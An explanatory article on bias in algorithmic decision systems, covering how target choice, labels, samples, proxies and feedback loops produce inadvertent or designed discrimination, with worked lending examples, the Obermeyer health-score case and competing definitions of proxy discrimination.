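# Inadvertent and designed bias in algorithmic decision systems, and what transparency reveals

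## What do inadvertent bias, designed bias and transparency mean?

Algorithmic bias is the systematic and unfair treatment of some groups of people by software that helps make decisions about them. Such software ranks job applicants, estimates whether borrowers will repay, selects benefit claims for investigation and rates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. All of these are *decision systems*, whether the decision follows automatically from the score or a person reviews it first. A system can disadvantage people because of a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. This is *designed bias* if a person chose that result, and *inadvertent bias* if the data and the way people built the system produced it without anyone intending it.

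Two claims recur in the literature: that most bias in algorithmic decision systems is inadvertent, and that disclosure exposes it. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of how these systems are developed.

### How a bank builds a decision system

In a thought experiment from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a bank uses a machine-learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that this is impossible because it kept race out of the program's data. The strength of that reply depends on how the bank made the program.

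The bank starts with past cases, such as its loan files from the last twenty years. For each borrower, the files hold *input variables*, such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode, and a record of how the loan turned out. Somebody must then choose the *target variable*, the quantity the system will predict. "Good borrower" is too vague for a computer. The bank might use "missed three payments in a row within two years", which sorts past borrowers into two classes, defaulted or repaid. It might instead use the profit on each loan, and then a customer who often pays late and runs up fees could count as excellent. Barocas and Selbst (2015) made the same point about hiring in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, a statement to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. They argued that reasonable people define a "good" employee in many ways, and that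 each definition can disadvantage a protected group to a greater or lesser degree.

Next comes training. A program works through the past cases and searches for the combination of inputs that best predicts the target. In the simplest kind of model the result is a list of *weights*, numbers that fix how far each input pushes the score up or down:

score = w₀ + w₁ × income + w₂ × debts + w₃ × years in job + w₄ × past default rate in the postcode

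Larger models have many more weights and a more complicated formula, but they are made in much the same way. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two programs in this process, a difference people often overlook. The bank's programmers write the "trainer", which turns data into a rule. That rule is the "screener", which scores each new applicant and is not written by hand.

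The bank reads the score as a chance of default and refuses loans above a cut-off, such as 20%. The cut-off is a business decision, and moving it changes who gets credit even if the model stays the same. A loan officer may make the final decision, but Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warns in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that people tend to follow a computer's advice, sometimes to limit their own responsibility.

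### A scale of intent

Suppose the applicant in the lawsuit is right that the bank rejects creditworthy Black applicants far more often than creditworthy white ones. This could have happened in at least five ways, which differ in what people at the bank wanted and knew.

Somebody could have written an explicit rule that adds risk points for Black applicants. A British medical school came close to this in the 1980s. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law in the Context* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes how an employee wrote a program to sort applications and gave negative weights to women and non-white applicants, so that its results would match the human selectors' choices. The Commission for Racial Equality concluded that the school had discriminated illegally.

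**Masking.** The bank could get the same result without using race in the code. Its staff could look for a *proxy*, a variable that carries information about race, and add postcode to the model because they found one where most residents are Black. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, define masking as intentional discrimination disguised as one of the unintentional kinds. They note that a prejudiced decision-maker can also skew the training data, but they consider masking more pernicious in the design of the model, where people have a lot of room for judgement.

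**Tolerated bias.** Suppose the bank included postcode only because it predicts default. An analyst later reports that it seriously disadvantages Black applicants, but the bank keeps it because the model is more accurate that way. Barocas and Selbst describe how Evolv, which built tools to predict how soon employees would quit, faced this choice. It found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors, but dropped the variable because it knew that American neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Other companies went on using it. They tolerated the bias if they knew what Evolv knew, and were careless if they never checked.

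**Carelessness.** A careless bank does not run the comparison at all. The student-loan company Earnest Operations is a recent example, on the authorities' account. In July 2025 it settled with Massachusetts for $2.5 million. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the company had failed to mitigate the risk that its AI models would harm non-white and non-citizen consumers. One input was the average default rate at the applicant's college. *Disparate Impact Lives*, a commentary by the law firm Paul Hastings, summarises the allegation that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations* adds the allegation that the company did not assess its models for discriminatory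 effects. No court ruled on these allegations. A company can also fail to mitigate a risk it knows about, so this might equally be a case of tolerated bias.

Training can introduce bias that nobody could readily have foreseen, by picking out an unexpected combination of variables. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine an electricity company whose payment problems are concentrated among people who drive one model of car, live in one postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. The company asks them for a deposit of €1,000 and their neighbours for €100. Ninety per cent of the first group have dark skin and 95% of the neighbours are white, but the company does not know this. A bank could make the same mistake with interest rates. No single variable looks suspicious in advance, but comparing outcomes by race would show the gap soon after launch.

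Sorting these cases into "designed" and "inadvertent" hides important differences. The explicit rule and masking are designed. Carelessness and the unforeseen combination are both inadvertent, but a bank that skipped an obvious test is more to blame than one that had no way of knowing. Tolerated bias doesn't fit well in either category. Inadvertent bias can also become a choice without any change to the code, once a manager receives the analyst's report and decides to do nothing. The difference may not be visible in the finished system, since a bank that picked postcode to keep Black customers out and a bank that picked it to predict default can end up with the same formula.

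Even a well-documented case can be classified as both inadvertent and designed bias. In 2018, Zuiderveen Borgesius listed the medical school as an example of biased training data, an unintentional route to discrimination. The later article with Gerards describes weights that the programmer added consciously. Both readings have some merit, because the programmer's stated aim was to make selection consistent, and he copied the selectors' prejudice to do it.

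### Sorting bias by origin

*Bias in Computer Systems* (Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, 1996) classifies bias by its origin, and *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) gives a short version of the classification. They call a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, and they distinguish three origins of bias.

*Preexisting bias* comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that are usually older than the software. If the bank's loan officers spent years refusing sound Black applicants, its files contain few Black borrowers on whom to base estimates. *Technical bias* arises from design problems, such as forcing something qualitative into numbers. An application form with a single box for monthly income makes people with irregular earnings look poorer than they are. *Emergent bias* appears only once a system is in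 use, often because the users have changed. The bank trains its model on long-standing customers, then starts lending to recent immigrants, whose short credit histories raise their scores.

This division is separate from the scale of intent. Preexisting bias can enter a system through somebody's conscious effort or, as Friedman and colleagues put it, "in spite of the best of intentions". But they also wanted a reasonable degree of freedom from bias to serve as a standard "against which negligence can be judged". Without some such standard, it is hard to distinguish carelessness from bad luck.

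### Three measures of group difference

Whatever its origin, bias has to show up as a difference between groups, and there are several ways to measure that difference. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply to the bank. The model puts each applicant in a low-risk band, where 10% would default, or a high-risk band, where 40% would. The bank lends only to the low-risk band.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
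|---|---|---|
| Low-risk band (approved) | 800 | 500 |
| High-risk band (refused) | 200 | 500 |
| Would have repaid, but refused | 120 | 300 |
| All who would repay | 840 | 750 |

The *selection-rate ratio* compares the share of each group that gets the loan:

selection-rate ratio = share of the group selected ÷ share of the most-selected group

For Black applicants this is 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 0.625. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

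The *difference in false positive rates* looks at mistakes. A false positive here is a person whom the system marks as a likely defaulter but who would have repaid:

false positive rate = people wrongly marked as defaulters ÷ all people who would repay

difference = rate in one group − rate in the other

The rate is 14% (120 ÷ 840) for white applicants and 40% (300 ÷ 750) for Black applicants, a difference of 26 percentage points.

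*Calibration* concerns whether a score means the same risk in each group. For every score s it requires that

P(default | score = s, white) = P(default | score = s, Black)

where P stands for probability. The bank's model meets this condition, since 10% of the low-risk band and 40% of the high-risk band default in both groups.

The model passes the calibration test but shows large gaps on the other two measures. Overall, 16% of the white applicants and 25% of the Black applicants would default, and Zuiderveen Borgesius reports that statisticians have shown that when underlying rates differ, a calibrated score cannot also have equal error rates unless it predicts perfectly. This result figured in a dispute over COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica objected to its unequal errors, and its maker, Northpointe, denied that it was unfair. The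 two sides disagreed mainly about which standard to apply.

The measures also require different data. Calculating a selection-rate ratio requires only the decisions and each applicant's group, while calculating a false positive rate also requires knowing who would have repaid. A real bank never learns this about the applicants it refuses, so it has to estimate.

### What there is to disclose, and to whom

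"Transparency" can refer to at least seven different things.

| What is open to view | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Code | The program that trains the model and the software that applies it |
| Input variables | The list: income, debts, years in job, postcode |
| Weights | The numbers in the scoring formula |
| Training data | Twenty years of loan files |
| Outcomes by group | Approvals, refusals and defaults, broken down by race |
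| Reasons for one decision | "Your debts are too high for your income" |
| The mere fact of automation | "Software scored your application" |

*Model transparency* means disclosing a system's code, input variables, weights or training data. *Outcome transparency* means disclosing its decisions and errors by group. Neither term covers giving reasons for a single decision or telling people that a decision was automated.

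Transparency depends as much on who receives the information as on what it contains. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that a customer whom the bank turns down on its website cannot see why, and cannot find out whether the system refuses a disproportionate share of women. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects to notice of the automation and "meaningful information about the logic involved". A data protection regulator has far stronger powers. It can enter premises, carry out audits and demand access to the systems. The public gets privacy notices, which few customers read but can alert journalists and researchers.

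Courts and auditors can inspect material that would do harm if published. Kroll and colleagues list the objections to full publication: people can game a rule they know, companies lose trade secrets, and loan files contain other people's financial details. They suggest that an organisation use cryptography to commit in advance to a particular version of its code and data, then reveal the contents to a court or auditing agency if a dispute arises.

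### Where the two claims come from

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) contains the best-known statement that most bias is inadvertent, describing discrimination from data mining as "almost always an unintentional emergent property" of an algorithm's use. The reason, according to their testimony, is that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from using elaborate statistics to disguise it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius likewise write that accidental discrimination by proxy "probably happens more often" than the deliberate kind.

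These are informed judgements, and none of them is based on a count of cases. The argument from cost was also about employers in 2015, and it weakens as the tools get cheaper. Any count would misclassify successful masking as inadvertent bias, because it looks like an accident.

The claim that disclosure exposes bias has a long history. Legal scholars had been calling for more transparency in automated processing for twenty years when Kroll and colleagues challenged the usual remedy, publishing source code. They argue that this is often neither necessary nor sufficient, and that with machine learning it shows the training method but not the rule that training produced. Kleinberg and colleagues agree that reading code will not settle what a system does, but they are much more hopeful about broader disclosure. If the law made organisations keep the training data, the objective and the model,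 and open them to experiment, an investigator could change one fact about an applicant and see how the score changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer. They warn that without such rules, bias could become harder to detect than it is now.

However, exposing bias can mean showing that outcomes are unequal or showing whether the bias was designed. A table of approvals by race would show the ratio of 0.625 at the imagined bank. To learn whether the bank included the postcode to exclude Black applicants, or kept it after the analyst's warning, an investigator would probably need the bank's emails and minutes, which are not among the seven things that transparency usually covers.

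## How does a system become biased when nobody writes the bias in?

Suppose no employee at the bank wanted to turn Black customers away, and no analyst warned that the model would do so. The bank could still reject creditworthy Black applicants more often than white ones, because existing inequality can enter at every stage of building the system. Barocas and Selbst traced these stages in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, and in 2018 Zuiderveen Borgesius turned their analysis into a list of six routes to discrimination. Five are unintentional: the choice of target variable, the labels on the training examples, how people collect those examples, the choice of input variables, and proxies. The sixth is deliberate discrimination, which includes masking.

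### The choice of target

A company that wants software to find "good" employees might define them as people who are rarely late. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that if people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic jams and late trains will delay them more often. The model will then score them lower, even if they do the job better than their colleagues. This will happen even if the attendance records are complete and correct.

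The best-documented example comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that selects patients for "high-risk care management", which gives them a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use a risk score to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, they apply scores of this type to about 200 million people a year in the United States. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the scheme. A score above the 55th percentile sent the case to the patient's own doctor, who could recommend enrolment.

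The program calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The researchers linked the 2013 to 2015 scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to their medical records and bills. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

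To estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this, the researchers simulated a different ranking. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of those put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The bias came from the target variable. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its makers had trained it to predict total medical costs. Its scores were about equally well calibrated for cost in both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a program that predicts cost accurately will, on average, rank Black patients below equally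 sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure why Black patients cost less, but they cite earlier research on poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes to Black patients.

The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target.

| Target variable | Black share of the top-scoring 3% | Share of all costs found in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions found in that 3% |
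|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones, and a hospital could have defended using any of them. But choosing one model over another could nearly double the number of Black patients at the top of the list.

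Doctors corrected little of this bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health in each score band would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers had unusual access to the program's inputs, scores and target, and to data on the patients' later health. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. Outsiders can usually document a gap but have to guess at its cause. These researchers found the cause by comparing the target with the medical records. The list of inputs alone would have been somewhat falsely reassuring, because race was not on it.

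When the researchers approached the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own records. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they then tried a new target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. At the time of publication, they were still working towards a version for general use.

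On 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the program, Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the program was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. In the letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, they called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". In July 2024 the financial services department told insurers to test the AI and outside data they use in underwriting and pricing, and to look for a less biased alternative if they find a disproportionate effect on a group, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*.

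### Labels that record past prejudice

A training example needs a label, such as "hired", "promoted" or "good performer", and the label is often somebody's opinion. Barocas and Selbst explain that if managers have rated disabled workers below colleagues who perform equally well, the program cannot detect the bias and treats the ratings as correct. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on its decisions will reject them too. The British medical school's program had a simpler form of this problem because its author copied the selectors' past choices.

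In the best-known commercial case, Amazon used historical data to develop a system for screening job applicants. Zuiderveen Borgesius, citing a 2018 Reuters report, writes that Amazon realised the system was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The data had led it to favour men, and Amazon stopped using it.

This result could have arisen because Amazon's recruiters undervalued women in the past, or because the files contained few successful women to learn from. In either case, a model that learns from past hires predicts whom the company would have chosen before, which is a good guide to who can do the job only if the company used to choose well.

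### Samples that leave people out

Even accurate labels can mislead if they come from an unrepresentative group of people. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of Street Bump, a smartphone app that Boston used to find damaged roads. Volunteers ran the app while driving, and it reported road conditions to the city. If fewer people in poor neighbourhoods own smartphones, the app will under-report the damage there and the city will repair less of it. Boston recognised the problem and aimed to correct for it.

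Small groups face a further difficulty, because training usually rewards a model for being right as often as possible overall. Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past employees, of whom 950 are young and 50 are older. Suppose also that different qualities predict success in each group. A model that is right about 90% of the young employees and 50% of the older ones is right 88% of the time:

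(950 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.88

A manager who sees only the 88% figure will probably be satisfied, although the model does no better than chance for older people. Barocas and Selbst warn of this situation, in which the model learns to select for whatever made the young majority successful and misses what makes older workers good at the job. An employer that has rarely hired from a group also has few records that could reveal the mistake.

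### The choice of variables

No employer can measure everything that matters about an applicant, so someone chooses a limited set of inputs. American employers often give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university. Barocas and Selbst argue that a university's reputation may reveal little about job skills, and that members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities at lower rates. Even when the data is accurate, it may be too coarse to tell a strong candidate from a weak one. An employer that relies on it will overlook capable people in those groups more often than in others.

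Collecting more detailed information about applicants sometimes helps. Barocas and Selbst report that some companies searched new sources of public data for skilled people whom other recruiters had missed, and that their tools made employers' workforces more diverse. But employers have to pay for more detailed information, while the name of an applicant's university is free. Whether to pay is a business decision, and when an employer decides not to, much of the harm falls on the applicants whom the cheaper measure misjudges.

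More detailed data does not remove proxies. Barocas and Selbst distinguish between models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good". A model that misjudges older workers is not good enough, and an employer can improve it by gathering better data on them. But if commuting distance, the variable that Evolv dropped, does predict who will quit, better data will only confirm the correlation.

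### Prices and feedback

Some bias appears only when a system operates alongside other people and businesses. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied a Facebook advertisement for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They worked with a small careers website, which ran the advertisement in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to both men and women over 18. Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women. Among people aged 25 to 34, Facebook showed it about 663,000 times to men and 496,000 times to women.

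Lambrecht and Tucker tested several explanations for the gap. Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of the time against 0.131%), which suggests that Facebook's software had not learned that women were less interested. This is not conclusive, since the figure covers only the women whom the software selected. Lambrecht and Tucker also asked 152 Americans how likely they would be to click, and men and women gave almost the same answers. Women were no scarcer than men on Facebook, and by most measures they used it more. The gap did not depend on women's education or employment in each country, which counts against the idea that the software had learned local prejudice.

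The remaining explanation was the price of advertising. Facebook sells advertising space by auction, and it recommended higher bids for women than for men, especially in the age group where the gap was widest. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that retailers compete for women because women control much of household spending. The careers website set the same maximum bid for everybody, so it would have lost more of the auctions for women. This did not show in its bills. It paid nothing for auctions it lost, so its cost per click was about 12 cents for both sexes.

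The researchers could not observe the auctions, so their explanation relies on the recommended bids. Still, men also saw the advertisement more when the researchers ran similar campaigns on three other platforms. The researchers tried to correct the imbalance with separate campaigns for men and women, but the platform refused because US law bars employers from aiming job advertisements at one sex. They add that a regulator who read the code would probably have found only software that kept advertisers' costs down.

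A system can also influence the data it later learns from. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how this can happen in policing. Police who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood record more crime there, and the records then seem to justify sending even more officers.

In a hypothetical city, two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 offences a year. The city has 100 police officers, and each detects and records five offences a year wherever they patrol. In the first year, 60 officers happen to work in North and 40 in South. At the end of every year, a program moves ten officers to the district with more recorded crime.

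| Year | Officers in North | Officers in South | Recorded offences in North | Recorded offences in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 300 | 200 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 350 | 150 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 400 | 100 |
| 4 | 90 | 10 | 450 | 50 |

In the fourth year North has nine times as much recorded crime as South, although people in the two districts offend equally often. A new model trained on all four years of records, which show 1,500 offences in North and 500 in South, would rate North as three times as dangerous. If more immigrants live in North, immigrants will also look more criminal in the data.

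The result depends on the rule for moving officers. If the program instead assigned them in proportion to recorded crime, the split would stay at 60 to 40 and the records at 300 and 200. The original imbalance would not grow, but nothing would correct it. Real police forces also receive reports from the public, which weakens the loop. A bank has less protection against a similar problem, because it never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

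### Stereotypes without a rule

In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that this kind of bias emerges from ordinary pattern-finding and needs no peculiar fault in the software. Her main example is k-nearest neighbours, a simple method. The program stores labelled examples, finds the k most similar to a new case, and gives the new case the label most of them have.

Johnson first uses the method to tell skis from snowboards by length and width. The program measures similarity as the distance between two points on a graph:

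distance = √[(length₁ − length₂)² + (width₁ − width₂)²]

If k is 5, and the nearest five examples are four snowboards and one ski, the program classifies the new object as a snowboard.

An engineer could use the same method to predict who is good with computers, with age as the input. If most of the older people in the training data are labeled "bad with computers", a new older person will get the same label. The program sorts people as if someone had written a rule that older people are bad with computers, but the code contains only a distance calculation and a vote. Johnson calls such biases "truly implicit".

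Johnson describes three ways the data might have ended up like this. The engineer may have collected them at a library on the day when teenagers were teaching residents of an assisted-living home to use social media. The person who labelled the examples may have been prejudiced against older people. Or the sample and labels may both be accurate, because older people in that society really are worse with computers on average, perhaps as a result of discrimination. Careful data collection would prevent the first two problems, but in the third case it would only reproduce the inequality more accurately. Johnson suspects that many real cases of algorithmic bias come from accurate data about an unequal society.

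She concludes that bias exists wherever anyone generalises from past cases to new ones, and that it has no purely algorithmic solution. She deliberately uses "bias" in a neutral sense, which covers a robot's assumption that light comes from above as well as prejudice against old people. Her argument therefore explains how a stereotype can operate without a rule, but it doesn't show that any particular unfair result is inevitable. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, trained three models with the same method on the same patients, and got very different results by changing what the models were trained to predict.

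### Associations from general text

A bank at least knows which loan files it used to train its model, but an employer that asks a language model to rank CVs is using a system whose training data nobody collected for hiring.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. At each step, the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that came next a little more probable. If writers use "she" near "nurse" more often than "he", the model predicts better by associating nurses with women. The adjustment works the same way whether a sentence came from employment statistics, a novel or an insult.

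Researchers demonstrated the effect before today's language models existed. In a 2017 experiment that Johnson describes, Caliskan and colleagues examined software that represents each word by numbers derived from the words around it. It was trained on 840 billion words from the web. The software associated female names more with family than with careers, and typical African-American names more with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives an example from Google Translate at about the same time. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", but in the program's English translations of Turkish sentences, a nurse became "she" and a doctor "he".

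Current models are much more capable, but their developers still begin by training them to predict general text. They then usually train the models further on people's ratings of their answers, which can suppress some associations but also brings in the raters' opinions. The employer has not chosen the text, the ratings or the resulting associations. Researchers have to test the models on hiring tasks to find out whether these associations alter a ranking of real applicants.

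### What people did decide

All these routes involve human choices, even when nobody intended the result. Orwat, in *Risks of Discrimination through the Use of Algorithms*, a study for Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, stresses that machine learning requires many design decisions and that the risk of discrimination often comes from them. Somebody decided that Impact Pro should predict cost, somebody at Amazon decided that past recruitment was a suitable model for the future, and Facebook decided to sell access to people by auction. Even in Johnson's example, an engineer picks age as the input, and she acknowledges that some of her examples rely on intentional choices.

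This objection is correct, but it conflicts less than it might seem with the view that most bias is inadvertent. Barocas and Selbst hold that view, but they also say designers have to consider the likely effect on protected groups when they define the target, or they will have no chance of avoiding it. People can make the choices that lead to bias without intending it, and how much blame they deserve depends largely on whether they could have foreseen it.

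In the health-care case, the manufacturer probably could have known about the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable target, note that it was standard across the industry, and present the episode as proof that bias can arise inadvertently. But they also report that researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on others with the same needs. The manufacturer had the data to check its own program, and it confirmed the gap when asked. This looks more like carelessness than bad luck. If the company had kept the old target after seeing those results, it would have been tolerating the bias.

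Facebook showed advertisers one average recommended bid for their whole audience, so the careers website would have had to request separate prices for men and women to find the difference. Facebook already had those prices. It had no particular reason to examine this one campaign, but it was in a far better position than the website to discover that its auctions could steer job advertisements away from women.

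Responsibility is often divided. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that an organisation may deploy a system after other people have made many of the important choices. The hospital used a score whose target the manufacturer had picked. Responsibility can be divided further with a language model. A developer assembles the training text, a software company turns the model into a recruiting product, and an employer uses it to reject applicants. All three can truthfully deny that they meant to disadvantage anyone, and quite possibly none of them has compared the results by group.

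## What makes a variable a proxy for race, sex or age?

A bank that holds no record of race can still sort people by race if another variable carries the same information. Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for loans in a town. The bank refuses everyone in postcode X and approves everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Live in postcode X (refused) | 100 | 400 |
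| Live elsewhere (approved) | 400 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 20% |

The selection-rate ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. Deleting group membership from the bank's files would not change this ratio, because the rule never used group membership.

Nobody at the bank has to invent this rule. Suppose 10% of group A and 20% of group B default, wherever they live. The bank's past records will then show:

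default rate in postcode X = (100 × 0.10 + 400 × 0.20) ÷ 500 = 18%

default rate elsewhere = (400 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.20) ÷ 500 = 12%

A program given people's postcodes but not their groups will rate postcode X as riskier and, with a cut-off of 15%, refuse everyone there. But within each group, people in postcode X default exactly as often as people elsewhere. The postcode predicts default only because it indicates, imperfectly, who belongs to group B. As a result, the bank turns away 100 people from group A whose risk is 10% and lends to 100 people from group B whose risk is 20%. Among people who would have repaid, it refuses 320 of the 400 in group B and 90 of the 450 in group A.

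Computer scientists use the term "redundant encoding" when information about a protected attribute is duplicated in other data. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes the example of a social network user whose sexual orientation can be guessed from the share of their friends who identify as gay men. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) distinguishes single variables that reveal a protected attribute, such as the name on a CV, from combinations of variables that reveal it together, such as a browsing history.

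Proxies are harder to remove when they come from a combination of variables. Xiang explains in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021) that many weak proxies can together make a strong one. Suppose a bank has 25 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, and for each fact the answer is yes for 60% of group B and 40% of group A. Guessing a person's group from one fact is right 60% of the time. If the facts are independent within each group, guessing from the majority of all 25 answers is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 facts, about 98%. Real facts about people overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly, but some developers have a great many facts to use. Xiang cites a child-welfare model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose developers could use more than 800 variables per person.

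Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, tested how removing race and variables correlated with it changes a model's predictions of loan default. They simulated loans using data from mortgage applications made in Boston in 1990, with about 50 variables for each applicant. They trained a model on 2,000 simulated borrowers and used it to predict default for 2,000 more. Its predictions differed for white, Black and Hispanic borrowers, and much of the difference remained when they left out race. Also leaving out the ten variables most correlated with race reduced the gap but did not close it.

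This does not prove that the remaining variables were standing in for race. Gillis and Spiess assumed in their simulation that race had no effect of its own on default, so the predictions differed because the borrowers' other characteristics differed. Whether that counts as proxy discrimination depends on the definition.

### Competing definitions

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares other researchers' definitions. Some rely on statistical dependence, some on causal effects and some on intentions.

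The simplest definition, statistical dependence, counts any variable that correlates with the protected attribute as a proxy. Postcode easily qualifies, since it predicts an applicant's group correctly 80% of the time, and it would qualify even if the bank ignored it. But nearly everything about a person correlates at least slightly with race, and the strength of the correlation depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a variable that has no correlation with the attribute worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. Even a strong correlation may not be enough to make a variable a proxy. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but it would be odd to say that a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is using a proxy for race.

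**Causal effect.** Other definitions require the variable to affect the decision. An auditor can test this by changing only an applicant's postcode and seeing whether the decision changes, as it does here. This test can miss indirect effects. If the bank replaced postcode with distance from its nearest branch, editing the postcode on the form would not change the decision, although moving the applicant across town would. A stricter version requires the use of the proxy to cause the gap between groups. The example meets this requirement too, because without postcodes the bank would have to treat all 1,000 applicants alike.

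**Intention.** A third approach looks at why somebody chose the variable. The standard example is redlining, in which American lenders refused to serve mostly Black districts after the law stopped them from openly considering race. On this view, the postcode rule is proxy discrimination if the bank adopted it to keep group B out, which is called masking, but not if the bank adopted it only because 18% is higher than 12%.

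*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful at least partly because of that harm. The definition covers both a bank that redlines and an honest bank. The practice is useful to the redlining bank because the bank aims to harm the group. The variable is useful to the honest bank because it reveals group membership, which predicts default. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) gives a simple example from car insurance, in which shopping at a men's clothing store predicts claims because it indicates the driver's sex.

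Prince and Schwarcz's main example shows how narrow their definition is. A life insurer uses a model to set prices and charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants. These variants are inherited and greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a family connection to these cancers, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. Black customers may suffer most from the higher prices, but Prince and Schwarcz conclude that membership is probably not a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well among people of the same race.

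The same distinction applies to postcodes. In a second hypothetical town, the same 1,000 applicants live at the same addresses, but a large employer in postcode X has closed, and whether they default depends on where they live, not on their group.

| Default rate | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Group A in postcode X | 10% | 18% |
| Group A elsewhere | 10% | 12% |
| Group B in postcode X | 20% | 18% |
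| Group B elsewhere | 20% | 12% |
| Everyone in postcode X | 18% | 18% |
| Everyone elsewhere | 12% | 12% |

A bank that records only postcodes has identical data for the two towns, so it will adopt the same rule in both, with the same ratio of 0.25. The definitions classify the results differently.

| Definition | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical dependence | Proxy | Proxy |
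| Causal effect on the decision | Proxy | Proxy |
| Intention | Only if the bank meant to exclude B | Only if the bank meant to exclude B |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Proxy | Only if the bank meant to exclude B |

Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct and that "proxy discrimination" names a cluster of related concerns, which apply to different degrees. This is reasonable, but the choice of definition determines what an auditor can object to. An auditor could object to almost every variable in a model under the first definition, but to none under the third without evidence of someone's motives. Prince and Schwarcz's definition usefully distinguishes the two towns, but it does not cover the 400 people from group B whom the bank refuses in the second, though they may still have a claim under disparate impact law.

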